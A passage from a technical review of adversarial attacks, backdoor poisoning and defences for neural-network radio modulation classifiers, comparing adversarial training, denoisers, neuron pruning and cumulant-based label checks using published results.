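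This fits the results in SafeAMC, where Maroto and colleagues saw QAM16 confused with QAM64 even on clean recordings at SNRs of 0 dB and above, where noise alone does not explain it. The other most affected pair was AM-DSB and WBFM. SafeAMC attributes this to errors in how RadioML 2016.10a was generated, which left AM-DSB recordings that contain only noise.

Noise can also make recordings of quite different modulations overlap heavily, even without an attack. At an SNR of −10 dB, the noise is ten times as powerful as the signal, so the evidence for the correct class is weak and a small perturbation can outweigh it. Ordinary labels give that class a probability of 1, which is too high for such recordings, and adversarial training pushes the model towards that probability throughout the ball of allowed perturbations around each one.

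### Accuracy before and after

The following experiments compare ordinary and adversarial training on the same kind of network, using clean and perturbed signals. The RadioML results come from SafeAMC. The others come from the later work on maximum likelihood labels, but those experiments used ordinary labels. In every case the attacker knew the network and added a PGD perturbation at its input, with the same SPR in training and testing. Results from different datasets cannot be compared, because the modulations, noise levels and number of attack steps differ.

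| Network and dataset | SNR | Perturbation | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2, RadioML 2018.01a | −20 to 30 dB | SPR 20 dB | 45.2% → 37.2% | 5.1% → 25.1% |
| ResNet, RadioML 2018.01a | −20 to 30 dB | SPR 20 dB | 60.8% → 36.1% | 17.7% → 32.5% |
| ResNet, simulated, Gaussian channel | −6 to 18 dB | SPR 20 dB | 85.9% → 57.4% | 19.5% → 54.7% |
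| ResNet, simulated, Gaussian channel, varied transmitters | Varied | SPR 20 dB | 85.8% → 59.6% | 20.6% → 55.5% |
| ResNet, simulated, fading channels | Varied | SPR 20 dB | 78.3% → 50.7% | 18.9% → 47.2% |

On RadioML 2018.01a, the ResNet was much more accurate than VT-CNN2 on clean signals before adversarial training and slightly less accurate afterward. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If every error matters equally and every attack is like the one tested, the ordinary ResNet classifies more signals correctly overall unless an attacker perturbs at least 63% of them. The threshold is about 29% for VT-CNN2, which lost less accuracy on clean signals and gained more on perturbed ones.

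Training on stronger perturbations lowers clean accuracy further. Training at an SPR of 15 dB reduced it to 32.4% for VT-CNN2 and 31.2% for the ResNet. Against attacks of that strength, VT-CNN2's accuracy was 21.4%, compared with 13.7% after training at 20 dB. The ResNet did not improve, scoring 28.1% after training at 15 dB and 28.6% after training at 20 dB.

Part of the accuracy loss comes from bad labels, and better labels can recover it. On the Gaussian channel, Maroto and colleagues raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 57.4% to 64.5% by discarding recordings that the ideal classifier assigned to a modulation other than their label, and to 67.0% by using the ideal classifier's probabilities as labels. Using the probabilities recovered about a third of the 28.5 points lost. The remaining loss could reflect real overlap between the 20 modulations, which include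 phase modulation with up to 256 phases, or the limits of this network and its training. On fading channels, using the probabilities recovered only 3.4 points, and discarding recordings slightly reduced accuracy.

### Computing time

Most of the extra time is spent on the PGD steps, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Training with ten PGD steps before each parameter update should therefore take roughly eleven times as long as ordinary training, and training with seven should take about eight times as long.

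*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the training times of two defenses on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. Adversarial training of a ResNet with ten PGD steps took 14.68 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. Training a separate network that removes perturbations before classification took 1.21 GPU-hours for the same number of epochs, about 8% as long. This denoiser trains faster because it uses clean signals and random noise, so there are no perturbations to compute.

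These figures do not measure how much adversarial training adds to ordinary training, since the two networks have different designs and tasks. Both defences also start from an already trained classifier. Once in use, the denoiser has to process every incoming signal, whereas an adversarially trained classifier runs as fast as before. The 14.68-hour run needed just one consumer graphics card, but Liu and colleagues used only the signals at an SNR of 10 dB, and a larger training set would take longer.

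Training on ready-made perturbations takes much less computing time. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) report 420 seconds for adversarial training and 382 seconds for training on clean signals, a difference of 10%. They computed the perturbations on separate substitute networks, which presumably explains the small difference. However, these perturbations do not target the current weaknesses of the network being trained, so this is a weaker form of adversarial training than using PGD against that network.

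### Removing the perturbation before classification

The denoiser designed by Liu and colleagues borrows from JiT ("Just image Transformers"), an image generator that predicts a clean picture directly from a noisy one. During training, the program mixes a clean recording x with random Gaussian noise n:

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·n.

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the clean recording at t = 1. The denoiser receives the mixture and t, and predicts the clean signal x. Its loss compares the predicted and true directions from the mixture to x, which is equivalent to dividing the squared error of the prediction by (1 − t)². An error of a given size therefore counts 100 times as much at t = 0.9 as at t = 0, so the training puts great weight on preserving signals that are already nearly clean.

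In use, the denoiser receives the incoming signal and a fixed denoising start time, t, which sets how much of the signal it treats as noise. It adds no noise of its own. At t = 0.700, it treats the signal as 30% noise by weight and alters it heavily, while at t = 0.900 it treats only 10% as noise. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after denoising on the 24 modulations of RadioML 2018.01a at an SNR of 10 dB. The DeepFool attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction.

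| Start time | Clean signals | PGD, ε = 0.100 | DeepFool, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 37.69% | 38.97% | 34.22% |
| 0.750 | 43.62% | 42.93% | 41.42% |
| 0.800 | 53.50% | 44.97% | 50.46% |
| 0.850 | 70.00% | 42.30% | 60.12% |
| 0.900 | 80.39% | 37.89% | 71.50% |

Denoising must be strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough to keep the details that distinguish one modulation from another. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the same trade-off for methods that clean images by adding noise and then removing it. The best start time also depends on the attack. Against PGD, it is 0.800 at ε = 0.100 and 0.750 at ε = 0.200, and a receiver cannot know the strength in advance. Liu and colleagues chose 0.850. Compared with 0.800, this loses 2.7 points under the weaker PGD attack but gains 16.5 points on clean signals.

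At that setting they report relative improvements over adversarial training of 10.20% in clean accuracy and at least 20.58% in robust accuracy under PGD. The clean-accuracy improvement implies that the adversarially trained network reached about 63.5%, a difference of about 6.5 percentage points. The advantage was smallest, at 4.09%, against one strength of an attack that adds momentum to its gradient steps, and largest against attacks that were not used in adversarial training. Under five steps of DeepFool, for example, the denoiser kept 60.12% accuracy and the adversarially trained network 30.16%.

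DeepFool is easy for a denoiser to counter, though, because the attack stops as soon as the signal crosses the classifier's decision boundary, and here it was set to overshoot by only 0.0001. Almost any change to the signal might push it back across, which would explain why the lightest denoising worked best against DeepFool.

A more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues describe no attack computed through the denoiser and classifier together. An attacker who knew about the denoiser could follow the gradient through both networks to look for a perturbation that survives denoising. The results suggest that their attacks did not do this. At a start time of 0.700, accuracy was slightly higher under PGD than on clean signals, which should not happen if the attack is working against the whole system. At 0.850, AutoAttack did less damage than PGD, although it combines four attacks and normally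 does more. In work on images, *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) tests its purifier more strictly, using attacks adapted to the defence, including PGD with 200 steps, where Liu and colleagues used ten. Until someone runs such a test on the radio denoiser, its advantage over adversarial training against an informed attacker remains unproven.

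*Design and Verification of Robust Modulation Recognition Framework Under Blind Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also cleans signals before classification and requires no knowledge of the attack. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a small set of internal values and then reconstructs it. A threshold computed from the statistics of these values identifies abnormal ones, and the network keeps only the strongest of the rest. The autoencoder is trained first to reconstruct signals accurately, then to make most internal values zero, and finally to keep the cleaned signal's meaning the same as the original's. It can be placed in front of an existing classifier, which doesn't need to be retrained.

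On a simulated dataset with 12 digital modulations and multipath fading, accuracy under attack was between 82.1% and 89.4%, depending on the classifier and the attack. But removing the autoencoder lowered accuracy under strong attacks by only 4.02% for a convolutional network and 2.36% for a transformer. The classifiers must have withstood those attacks fairly well without it, so it cannot account for most of the high accuracy. The white-box attacks may also have been poorly tuned, because attacks that aimed for one particular wrong class caused more errors than attacks that accepted any wrong class, although the second task should be easier.

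### Attacks outside the training set

Adversarial training works best against the attack used in training. In SafeAMC, VT-CNN2 trained at an SPR of 20 dB lost almost half its robust accuracy when the attack strengthened to 15 dB, although the ResNet lost much less. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* that networks trained on FGSM, BIM or PGD did relatively well when tested against the same method. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small misleading perturbation, adversarial training did worse than a simpler defence that adds random noise.

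Dong and colleagues propose to find the moments in a recording where an attack does most harm and delete them. They measure harm with Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. The Shapley value of input i, out of n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the network's output for the correct class when it sees only the inputs in S. The formula averages how much input i adds to the output. A negative value means that the input makes the correct answer less likely. A RadioML 2016.10a recording has 256 inputs and therefore far too many sets to check, so the method approximates the values from gradients.

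A separate network first checks each incoming signal for a perturbation. If it detects none, the signal goes to the original classifier. To handle attacked signals, the program computes Shapley values on 330 labelled recordings subjected to the same attack, sums them at each of the 128 time positions, and deletes the positions with the most negative totals. It then fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on 2,000 shortened adversarial recordings and uses that copy for attacked signals. This largely avoids the loss of clean accuracy, because the detector correctly identifies about 97% of clean signals, which then go to the original classifier.

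At ε = 0.1, the method raised accuracy over the undefended classifier by about 25 points under FGSM, 51 under BIM and 34 under PGD. It also beat ordinary adversarial training at medium and high attack strengths, although PGD training remained competitive up to ε = 0.025, the strength used for training. Fine-tuning without deleting any positions did markedly worse, so the deletions contribute. An earlier version, described in *Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), improved accuracy by 15–20% but was tested only against FGSM.

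The new method's main weakness is that it needs labelled recordings altered by the same attack as the unknown signals. A cooperating transmitter could send known signals, but an attacker could leave those alone or perturb them differently. The comparison also favours the new method, because ordinary adversarial training uses no sample of the current attack. With 40 labelled recordings, accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 8.69% lower than with 330. The attacks target only the classifier's loss and are not designed to evade the detector. The tests of real and labelled signals used only SNRs above 7 dB, where noise causes the least confusion between modulations.

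Owfi and colleagues try to prepare a classifier for attacks and channels absent from its training. They use meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly. Each training task uses perturbations made by applying one attack method to one substitute network. The program copies the classifier, adjusts the copy on some of the task's signals, and tests it on the others. It then updates the original classifier to reduce the copy's loss on that test. After many tasks, the original should be a good starting point for adapting to a new attack.

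A second stage adapts the classifier to a new radio environment, using many unlabelled signals and a few labelled ones. An additional network learns to predict from the classifier's internal features whether a signal comes from the old environment or the new one. The classifier learns features that make these predictions less accurate but still let it identify the modulation, which encourages it to rely on what the two environments share.

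Owfi and colleagues trained on RadioML 2016.10a and tested on perturbed signals from RadioML 2018.01a, using seven modulations that appear in both. They report error rates, which are converted to accuracies here. For the results in the last two columns, the models were given ten labelled signals per modulation from RadioML 2018.01a.

| Initial training | No adaptation | Fine-tuning | Domain adaptation |
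|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 20.5% | 22.9% |
| Clean signals | 20.4% | 36.2% | 43.9% |
| Adversarial training | 34.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial meta-learning | 46.4% | 54.8% | 60.9% |

When the dataset changed and an attack was present, training on clean signals alone gave accuracy little better than the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven modulations. Meta-learning helped most at every stage. Its initial training took 610 seconds, compared with 420 for adversarial training, but it then needed only five labelled signals per modulation to reach roughly the accuracy that adversarial training reached with 15. Its final adaptation took 0.46 seconds instead of 1.75.

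The network had already met every attack method used in the "unseen" test attacks, though not with perturbations computed for the new dataset. Five attack methods and eleven substitute networks made 55 combinations, of which 50 served for training and five for testing. Each method appeared in eleven combinations, so holding back five could not exclude any method from training. All the attacks were also black-box, computed on the substitutes and then transferred, so the results do not show how the network would withstand an attacker who knew its parameters. Owfi and colleagues measured accuracy only under attack, so their results also do not show how much the method reduces clean accuracy, or how much of its advantage comes from adapting to the new dataset rather than from resisting the perturbations.

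## Whether adversarial training removes a backdoor

Adversarial training removes some backdoors, leaves others in place and can strengthen some. The outcome depends on the trigger, the kind of perturbation used in training and the labels on the poisoned examples. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification. No published study seems to have trained a radio classifier adversarially on poisoned data and measured how the attack success rate changed. Salmi and Bogucka's 2026 review of radio defences lists random rotation of the training data, activation clustering (which looks for groups among the network's internal outputs) and neuron pruning, but not adversarial training.

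### Arguments for and against

Suppose an attacker adds a faint trigger to some QAM16 signals and labels them 8PSK. If the trigger is smaller than the largest perturbation permitted in adversarial training, the training penalises the network for classifying a clean QAM16 signal as anything else when the trigger is added. Clean signals usually far outnumber poisoned ones, so the network should learn to ignore the trigger and classify the poisoned signals as QAM16 despite their false labels.

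An experiment in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) fits this account. With 5% of the training data poisoned, an ordinary network's predictions differed from only 1% of its training labels, so it had learned most of the false ones. For a network trained with PGD, the figure was 7%, compared with 2% without poison. This increase of five percentage points equals the poisoned share, which suggests that the network had not learned the false labels. The paper proposes using the error on perturbed training examples as a warning of poisoning, because it rose from 9% without poison to 13% at this level and 41% at the highest level tested. The warning would be harder to interpret for radio signals, because adversarially trained modulation classifiers often misclassify half or more of perturbed signals even without poisoning.

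The argument against adversarial training removing a backdoor is that the training program treats false labels as correct. Around each poisoned signal, it penalises every classification except 8PSK. If the trigger is large enough, the balls around clean and poisoned signals do not overlap, so the clean labels do not conflict with the false one. Training then teaches the network to classify the poisoned signal and every slight variation of it as 8PSK, which makes the false association more robust.

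### How far a rotation moves a signal

The phase-rotation trigger shows how easily a trigger can fall outside the ball. When a point at distance r from the origin turns through an angle t, it ends up 2r sin(t/2) from where it started. Every I/Q sample in the recording turns through the same angle, so the whole recording moves by

‖x_t − x‖₂ = 2 sin(t/2) ‖x‖₂,

where x_t is the rotated recording. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of −10 dB, the formula for ε given earlier allows a radius of 0.095‖x‖₂, which covers rotations of up to about 5.5 degrees. A rotation of 45 degrees moves the recording by 0.77‖x‖₂, about eight times as far. The table gives the largest rotation that fits within several limits used in radio experiments, treating the recording as free of noise where the limit is an SPR.

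| Perturbation limit | Radius, as a multiple of ‖x‖₂ | Largest rotation inside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| PNR −10 dB at an SNR of 10 dB | 0.095 | 5.5° |
| SPR 20 dB | 0.100 | 5.7° |
| SPR 15 dB | 0.178 | 10.2° |
| PNR 0 dB at an SNR of 10 dB | 0.302 | 17.3° |

A larger ball would not solve the problem. Including the 45-degree rotation requires a radius of 0.77‖x‖₂, which allows perturbations with up to 59% of the recording's power. That is nearly four times the power needed to move QPSK halfway to BPSK, so many perturbed signals would no longer match their labels. The rotation does not change the label, since a rotated QAM16 signal is still QAM16. But an ordinary ball extends equally in all directions, so it cannot include the rotation without including equally large changes that turn one modulation into another.

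The false labels may also make the trigger easier to use. If the attacker rotates the poisoned signals by 45 degrees and the ball covers 5.5 degrees either way, adversarial training pushes the network towards the target class for any rotation between 39.5 and 50.5 degrees. An attacker whose phase was slightly wrong would then be more likely to succeed. This follows from the geometry, but nobody seems to have tested it.

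The size of the trigger alone does not determine whether adversarial training removes a backdoor. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu considered a wide range of angles and report that a small one is sufficient, so some of their triggers may lie inside the ball. Adversarial training can also remove a backdoor whose trigger lies outside the ball, as it has in some image experiments, because it changes which features the network relies on everywhere.

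### Random rotation as a defence

The closest evidence from radio is Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's test of a simpler defence. They rotated the training signals by random angles so that the network would train on each modulation in many orientations. At an SNR of 10 dB, this lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 52%. When the receiver also rotated each incoming signal by a random angle from the same range, clean accuracy fell to 37%. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu concluded that the defence was not usable.

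This is data augmentation, not adversarial training, because the program selected the angles without using the network. The results also omit the attack success rate, so they show only the defence's drawbacks. Random angles spread evenly around the circle should stop the trigger from working, but the false labels would remain in the data as ordinary labelling errors.

The drop in accuracy is surprisingly large, since rotation does not change the modulation. The network may have relied on regular phases in the simulated recordings, which random rotation would remove. This would also explain why accuracy fell further when the test signals lost their familiar phases. On recordings whose phases already varied, the same defence might reduce accuracy much less. The figures probably cover more than the two modulations in the attack experiment, because guessing between two would give 50%.

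### When adversarial training strengthens a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained image classifiers both normally and adversarially on the same kind of poisoned data. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). The trigger was a small sticker in the bottom-right corner, and they poisoned 5% of the training images. All the poisoned images already belonged to the target class, so their labels were correct, which makes this a clean-label attack. The table shows the change from ordinary to adversarial training.

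| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% → 98.8% | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% → 79.3% | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% → 55.5% | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

Adversarial training worked as intended, but it also made the backdoor far more effective and let the attacker succeed with fewer poisoned images or a smaller trigger. With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the attack success rate was 15.2% after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. With a single-pixel trigger, the rate rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

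Weng and colleagues explain this by the features that each network uses. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns that break under small perturbations, as SafeAMC's plots suggested for radio signals, and more on features that survive them. A sticker that appears only in the target class is such a feature. But in their experiments, a subtler trigger that removed the blue from a few pixels also worked better after adversarial training, which complicates the explanation.

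The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, preferred to say that robust models more readily learn triggers consistent with the class. In the radio rotation attack, the trigger contradicts the class because the attacker labels QAM16 signals as 8PSK. This attack already succeeds more than 90% of the time with ordinary training, so adversarial training can't raise its success rate much. The clean-label result matters more for an attacker who can alter signals but not labels, for example by adding a trigger only to genuine 8PSK transmissions before they are recorded.

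Adversarial training can also interfere with other defences. Weng and colleagues tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. When the poisoned images were falsely labelled and the network was trained normally, all the images the defence removed were poisoned. When the poisoned images were correctly labelled and the network was adversarially trained, only 48.2% of the removed images were poisoned. Half of the target class was poisoned in that test, so removing images from it at random would have done about as well. The two tests differed in both labelling and training method, so they do not show how much each contributed.

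They saw the opposite effect with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the trained network and trains the network to ignore it. For a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% on an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. The labels again differed between the two cases.

### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

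Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the type and size of the training perturbations. With the usual ℓ∞ limit, they saw the same effect as Weng and colleagues, but not once the limit was large enough. On CIFAR-10, attacks using a small checkerboard patch succeeded every time at a limit of 12 out of 255 brightness levels. At 16 levels, the attack success rate dropped almost to zero, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%. The black-and-white patch changes many pixels by far more than 16 levels, so adversarial training removed a trigger that greatly exceeded the training limit.

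Gao and colleagues got much better results against the patch by moving pixels slightly than by changing their brightness. They suggest that this distorts the patch. When the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image, moving pixels left the attack success rate at around 80%, but small brightness changes easily removed the backdoor. The table compares the better kind of adversarial perturbation for each trigger with random perturbations that reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount.

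| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Checkerboard patch | Random pixel movements | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Checkerboard patch | Adversarial pixel movements | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Blended picture | Adversarial brightness changes, up to 4 levels | 87.2% | 4.6% |

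A defender does not normally know the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of perturbation. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate averaged 5.5% after training, but clean accuracy dropped by almost 20 percentage points. Their method does not need a clean dataset or have to identify the poisoned images.

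Gao and colleagues also designed an attack for an opponent who knows about the defence. At its strongest setting, it succeeded 48.7% of the time against ordinary training and 2.5% against adversarial training. They suspect it failed because the optimisation was too hard to solve well, so a better attack may exist.

For radio, the closest counterpart to moving pixels would be to rotate the signal by the angle that most increases the loss. The angle is the only variable, so a program could search by trying a range of values. A search over the whole circle would cover a rotation trigger of any size. The signals' labels would remain correct, which they would not after an equally large ordinary perturbation. However, the random-rotation test suggests that clean accuracy could suffer, and a rotation-based defence might not help against an amplifier-distortion trigger.

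Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, give a reason to expect such gaps. Their method imitates the poisoning itself. It splits each training batch into two parts, uses one to construct an attack on the current network, and then trains on both with the original labels. For patch triggers, they could imitate the attacker by pasting random patches onto the training images. The next table gives the results for a patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

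| Patches added in training | Success with a noise trigger | Success with a logo trigger | Training time, noise case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 17 minutes |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | 20 minutes |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 17 minutes |
| Patches optimised to cause errors | 62.7% | 79.9% | 6 hours 8 minutes |

Training on noise helped against the noise trigger but did little against the logo. Training on pieces of other images helped against both, and clean accuracy stayed above 91%. The optimised patches were slow to compute and hardly useful, perhaps because the worst patch is hard to find. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that adversarial perturbations beat random ones, probably because gradient search works well for small changes to the whole image but badly for a patch. Varied patches may therefore train the network better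 than poorly optimised ones.

Geiping and colleagues also tested ordinary adversarial training against a different attack, which poisons training images to make the network misclassify one particular image. The defender retrained only the last layer of an already trained network. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials without a defence and in one with adversarial training, but accuracy fell from 92.0% to 77.8% and training took 42 minutes instead of 8. Training that imitated the poisoning let two attacks succeed, kept accuracy at 88.6% and took about 40 minutes. Activation clustering stopped every attack, kept accuracy at 91.3% and took 7 minutes. But it failed completely against the patch triggers, so it is not a general substitute.

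Researchers still describe a general tendency for robustness to evasion attacks to conflict with robustness to backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five studies and concludes that models trained to resist certain evasion attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. Gao and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because the conclusion is limited to "certain" attacks and so allows exceptions for perturbations that match the trigger.

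### Unlearning a backdoor after training

A defender who receives a finished network can use adversarial perturbations to repair it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, start from the poisoned network and a small set of n clean, correctly labelled examples. They adjust the parameters θ to solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(θ, xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ].

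This looks like adversarial training, but it uses one perturbation δ, limited in size by C, for all the examples. A trigger also works on many inputs, so a perturbation that fools the network on all the clean examples may resemble the trigger. Training with the correct labels then teaches the network to ignore the perturbation. The main argument against adversarial training on poisoned data doesn't apply here, because the clean set contains no false labels.

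Simply alternating between finding δ and updating the network gave erratic results over 20 runs. The most harmful perturbation changes as the network changes, and the usual update ignores this. Zeng and colleagues write the average loss in the formula as H and use the gradient

∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ.

The first term is the ordinary gradient, which treats δ as fixed. The second accounts for how δ changes with the parameters. Calculating that change exactly takes too much compute, so the program approximates it with a few steps of an iterative solver.

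With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced the success rate of a white-square trigger from 98.3% to 12.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.4%. Random guessing among ten classes would give a rate of about 10%. The method took an average of 6.8 seconds to bring the attack success rate below 20%, far less than adversarial training from scratch. With only 100 clean images, it reduced the success rate of a watermark trigger from almost 100% to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%.

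A single added pattern does not describe a phase rotation well. Turning a signal by 90 degrees moves the two BPSK points in opposite directions, so the change depends on the message, and no fixed δ can reproduce it for every recording. The method of Zeng and colleagues may still work, because they report that it also worked against image triggers that are not simple additions, including slight warping. For radio, a defender could replace δ with a shared rotation angle. The defender would still need correctly labelled signals from a trusted source. A cooperating transmitter or a simulator could provide them if the signals were similar enough to those in use.

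### Finding the neurons that carry a backdoor

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, perturb the network's neurons instead of its inputs. They multiply each neuron's weights and bias by factors slightly above or below 1, and use PGD to find the factors that cause the most errors on clean data. Under perturbations of the same size, a backdoored network made more errors than an untampered one, and most of its errors were misclassifications into the target class, even without the trigger. They explain that neurons serving the backdoor are nearly inactive on clean inputs, but a suitable increase in their weights or bias can activate them.

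To remove these neurons, the method gives each one a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It then chooses the masks to minimise

α × (loss on clean data) + (1 − α) × (worst loss on clean data under neuron perturbations),

where α sets the balance between clean accuracy and removal of the backdoor. Neurons that make the network fragile end up with small masks, and the method deletes those below a threshold. The program alternates between perturbing the neurons and updating the masks, and does not retrain the weights afterwards. The ResNet-18 network in the experiments has about 11 million parameters but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to learn and a small clean dataset is enough.

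With 500 clean images, the method reduced the attack success rate to below 4% for all six attacks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) claims to expose more of the neurons involved by instead making the network forget the clean data and then relearn it before pruning.

Neuron pruning is probably easier to transfer to radio than the input perturbations, because it requires no assumption about the trigger's shape. The same search could apply to a rotation, an added waveform or amplifier distortion. VT-CNN2 has only 592 filters and neurons before its output layer, so there would be even fewer masks to learn. However, a small network may use the same neurons for the backdoor and for ordinary classification, in which case pruning would reduce accuracy more than it did in the image experiments. Clean recordings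 at low SNR would add many errors unrelated to the backdoor, so a defender might do better to search with high-SNR recordings and then check accuracy across the full SNR range.

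## Checking the training data and the model's activations

A defender who has the training data can look for poison in it. The simplest check compares each label with the signal's measured properties and needs no neural network. In other checks, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and looks for recordings that produce unusual activations (the output values of the network's neurons).

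### Comparing labels with higher-order statistics

The phase-rotation attack leaves a contradiction in the dataset: QAM16 signals labelled 8PSK. Some of the older hand-designed statistics can expose it. Among the most common are fourth-order cumulants, which are built from averages of powers of the received symbols. Treating each symbol as a complex number y = I + jQ, *Polar Feature Based Deep Architectures for Automatic Modulation Classification Considering Channel Fading* (2018) gives the formulas

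C20 = mean(y²), C21 = mean(|y|²),

C40 = mean(y⁴) − 3 C20²,

C42 = mean(|y|⁴) − |C20|² − 2 C21².

Dividing C40 and C42 by C21² removes the effect of signal strength. Rotating a signal's phase multiplies both terms of C40 by the same complex number of length 1, so |C40| stays the same. C42 depends only on magnitudes, so it doesn't change either. *Modulation Classification of MIMO-OFDM Signals* (Liu, Haimovich and colleagues, 2013) uses |C40| and C42 because its receiver does not know the signal's phase. The table gives the values for long, noise-free signals with all symbols equally likely.

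| Modulation | Size of C40 | C42 |
|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| PAM4 | 1.36 | −1.36 |
| QPSK | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8PSK | 0 | −1.00 |
| QAM16 | 0.68 | −0.68 |
| QAM64 | 0.62 | −0.62 |

To check a label, a program computes the two numbers for the recording, finds the nearest row and compares that row's modulation with the label. A rotated QAM16 signal labelled 8PSK should give about 0.68 and −0.68 at any rotation angle, instead of the 0 and −1 expected for 8PSK. Huang and colleagues call this check particularly effective against rotation, but they infer this from the mathematics and do not report a detection rate.

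Real recordings make the check harder. The values in the table describe symbols, so the receiver first has to recover the symbols and undo the channel. Gaussian noise adds nothing to C40 or C42 on average, but it adds to C21. At an SNR of 0 dB, the received power is twice the signal power, and dividing by its square reduces QAM16's 0.68 to 0.17. The receiver can correct this if it knows the noise power, as *Automatic Modulation Classification using a Waveform Signature* (2024) points out. A drifting carrier frequency rotates the phase during the recording, so the fourth powers partly cancel and C40 shrinks towards the value for 8PSK. C42 is more reliable in that case.

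Short recordings are another difficulty. The fourth powers of 8PSK symbols average to zero because they take two opposite values equally often. With only 16 symbols, they don't cancel completely, and the average typically has a size of about 0.25. Many correct labels would therefore look doubtful, so a defender would do better to count disagreements across a whole class than to trust each one. If far more 8PSK recordings resembled QAM16 than noise could explain, that would suggest tampering.

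Some false labels would go undetected even with long recordings. QAM16 and QAM64 differ by only 0.06 in both columns, and *Low Complexity Kolmogorov-Smirnov Modulation Classification* (2011) notes that the differences get smaller for larger constellations. The table also has no rows for analogue modulations, which do not use a fixed set of symbols.

### Poison that matches its label

Huang and colleagues designed their hidden backdoor attack to avoid this kind of contradiction. In their main example, the attacker wants the receiver to mistake 8PSK for BPSK. To poison the training data, the attacker very slightly alters genuine BPSK recordings and keeps their correct labels. The alteration makes a network's internal features for each recording resemble those of an 8PSK signal that carries the trigger, a short burst of random values. When the classifier is in use, the attacker transmits the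 burst on top of someone else's 8PSK signal.

The alteration changes each I or Q value by at most 0.0001, which is less than 0.2% of a typical RadioML value and would change its fourth power by less than 1%. A cumulant classifier would still identify the signal as BPSK, in agreement with its label. Huang and colleagues make the same argument and show that the constellation plots of a clean and a poisoned recording look alike at an SNR of 18 dB, but they do not report running a cumulant classifier on the poisoned data.

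Huang and colleagues trained VT-CNN2 to distinguish 8PSK from BPSK, using 250 clean 8PSK recordings, 150 clean BPSK recordings and 100 poisoned ones at each SNR. With a long enough burst, the attack succeeded almost every time at every SNR tested, and the network made few errors on clean signals above −5 dB. The attacker needs more knowledge than for a rotation, because they assume that the receiver starts from a pre-trained VT-CNN2, and the attacker computes the features on that network.

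### Flagging outliers by median absolute deviation

If poisoned recordings look normal, their activations may not. A simple way to find unusual values is the median absolute deviation,

MAD = median |Xᵢ − median(X)|,

where X is the set of values being checked. The anomaly index of a value Xᵢ is

|Xᵢ − median(X)| / (1.4826 × MAD),

and the usual rule flags values with an index above 2. The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the values follow a normal distribution.

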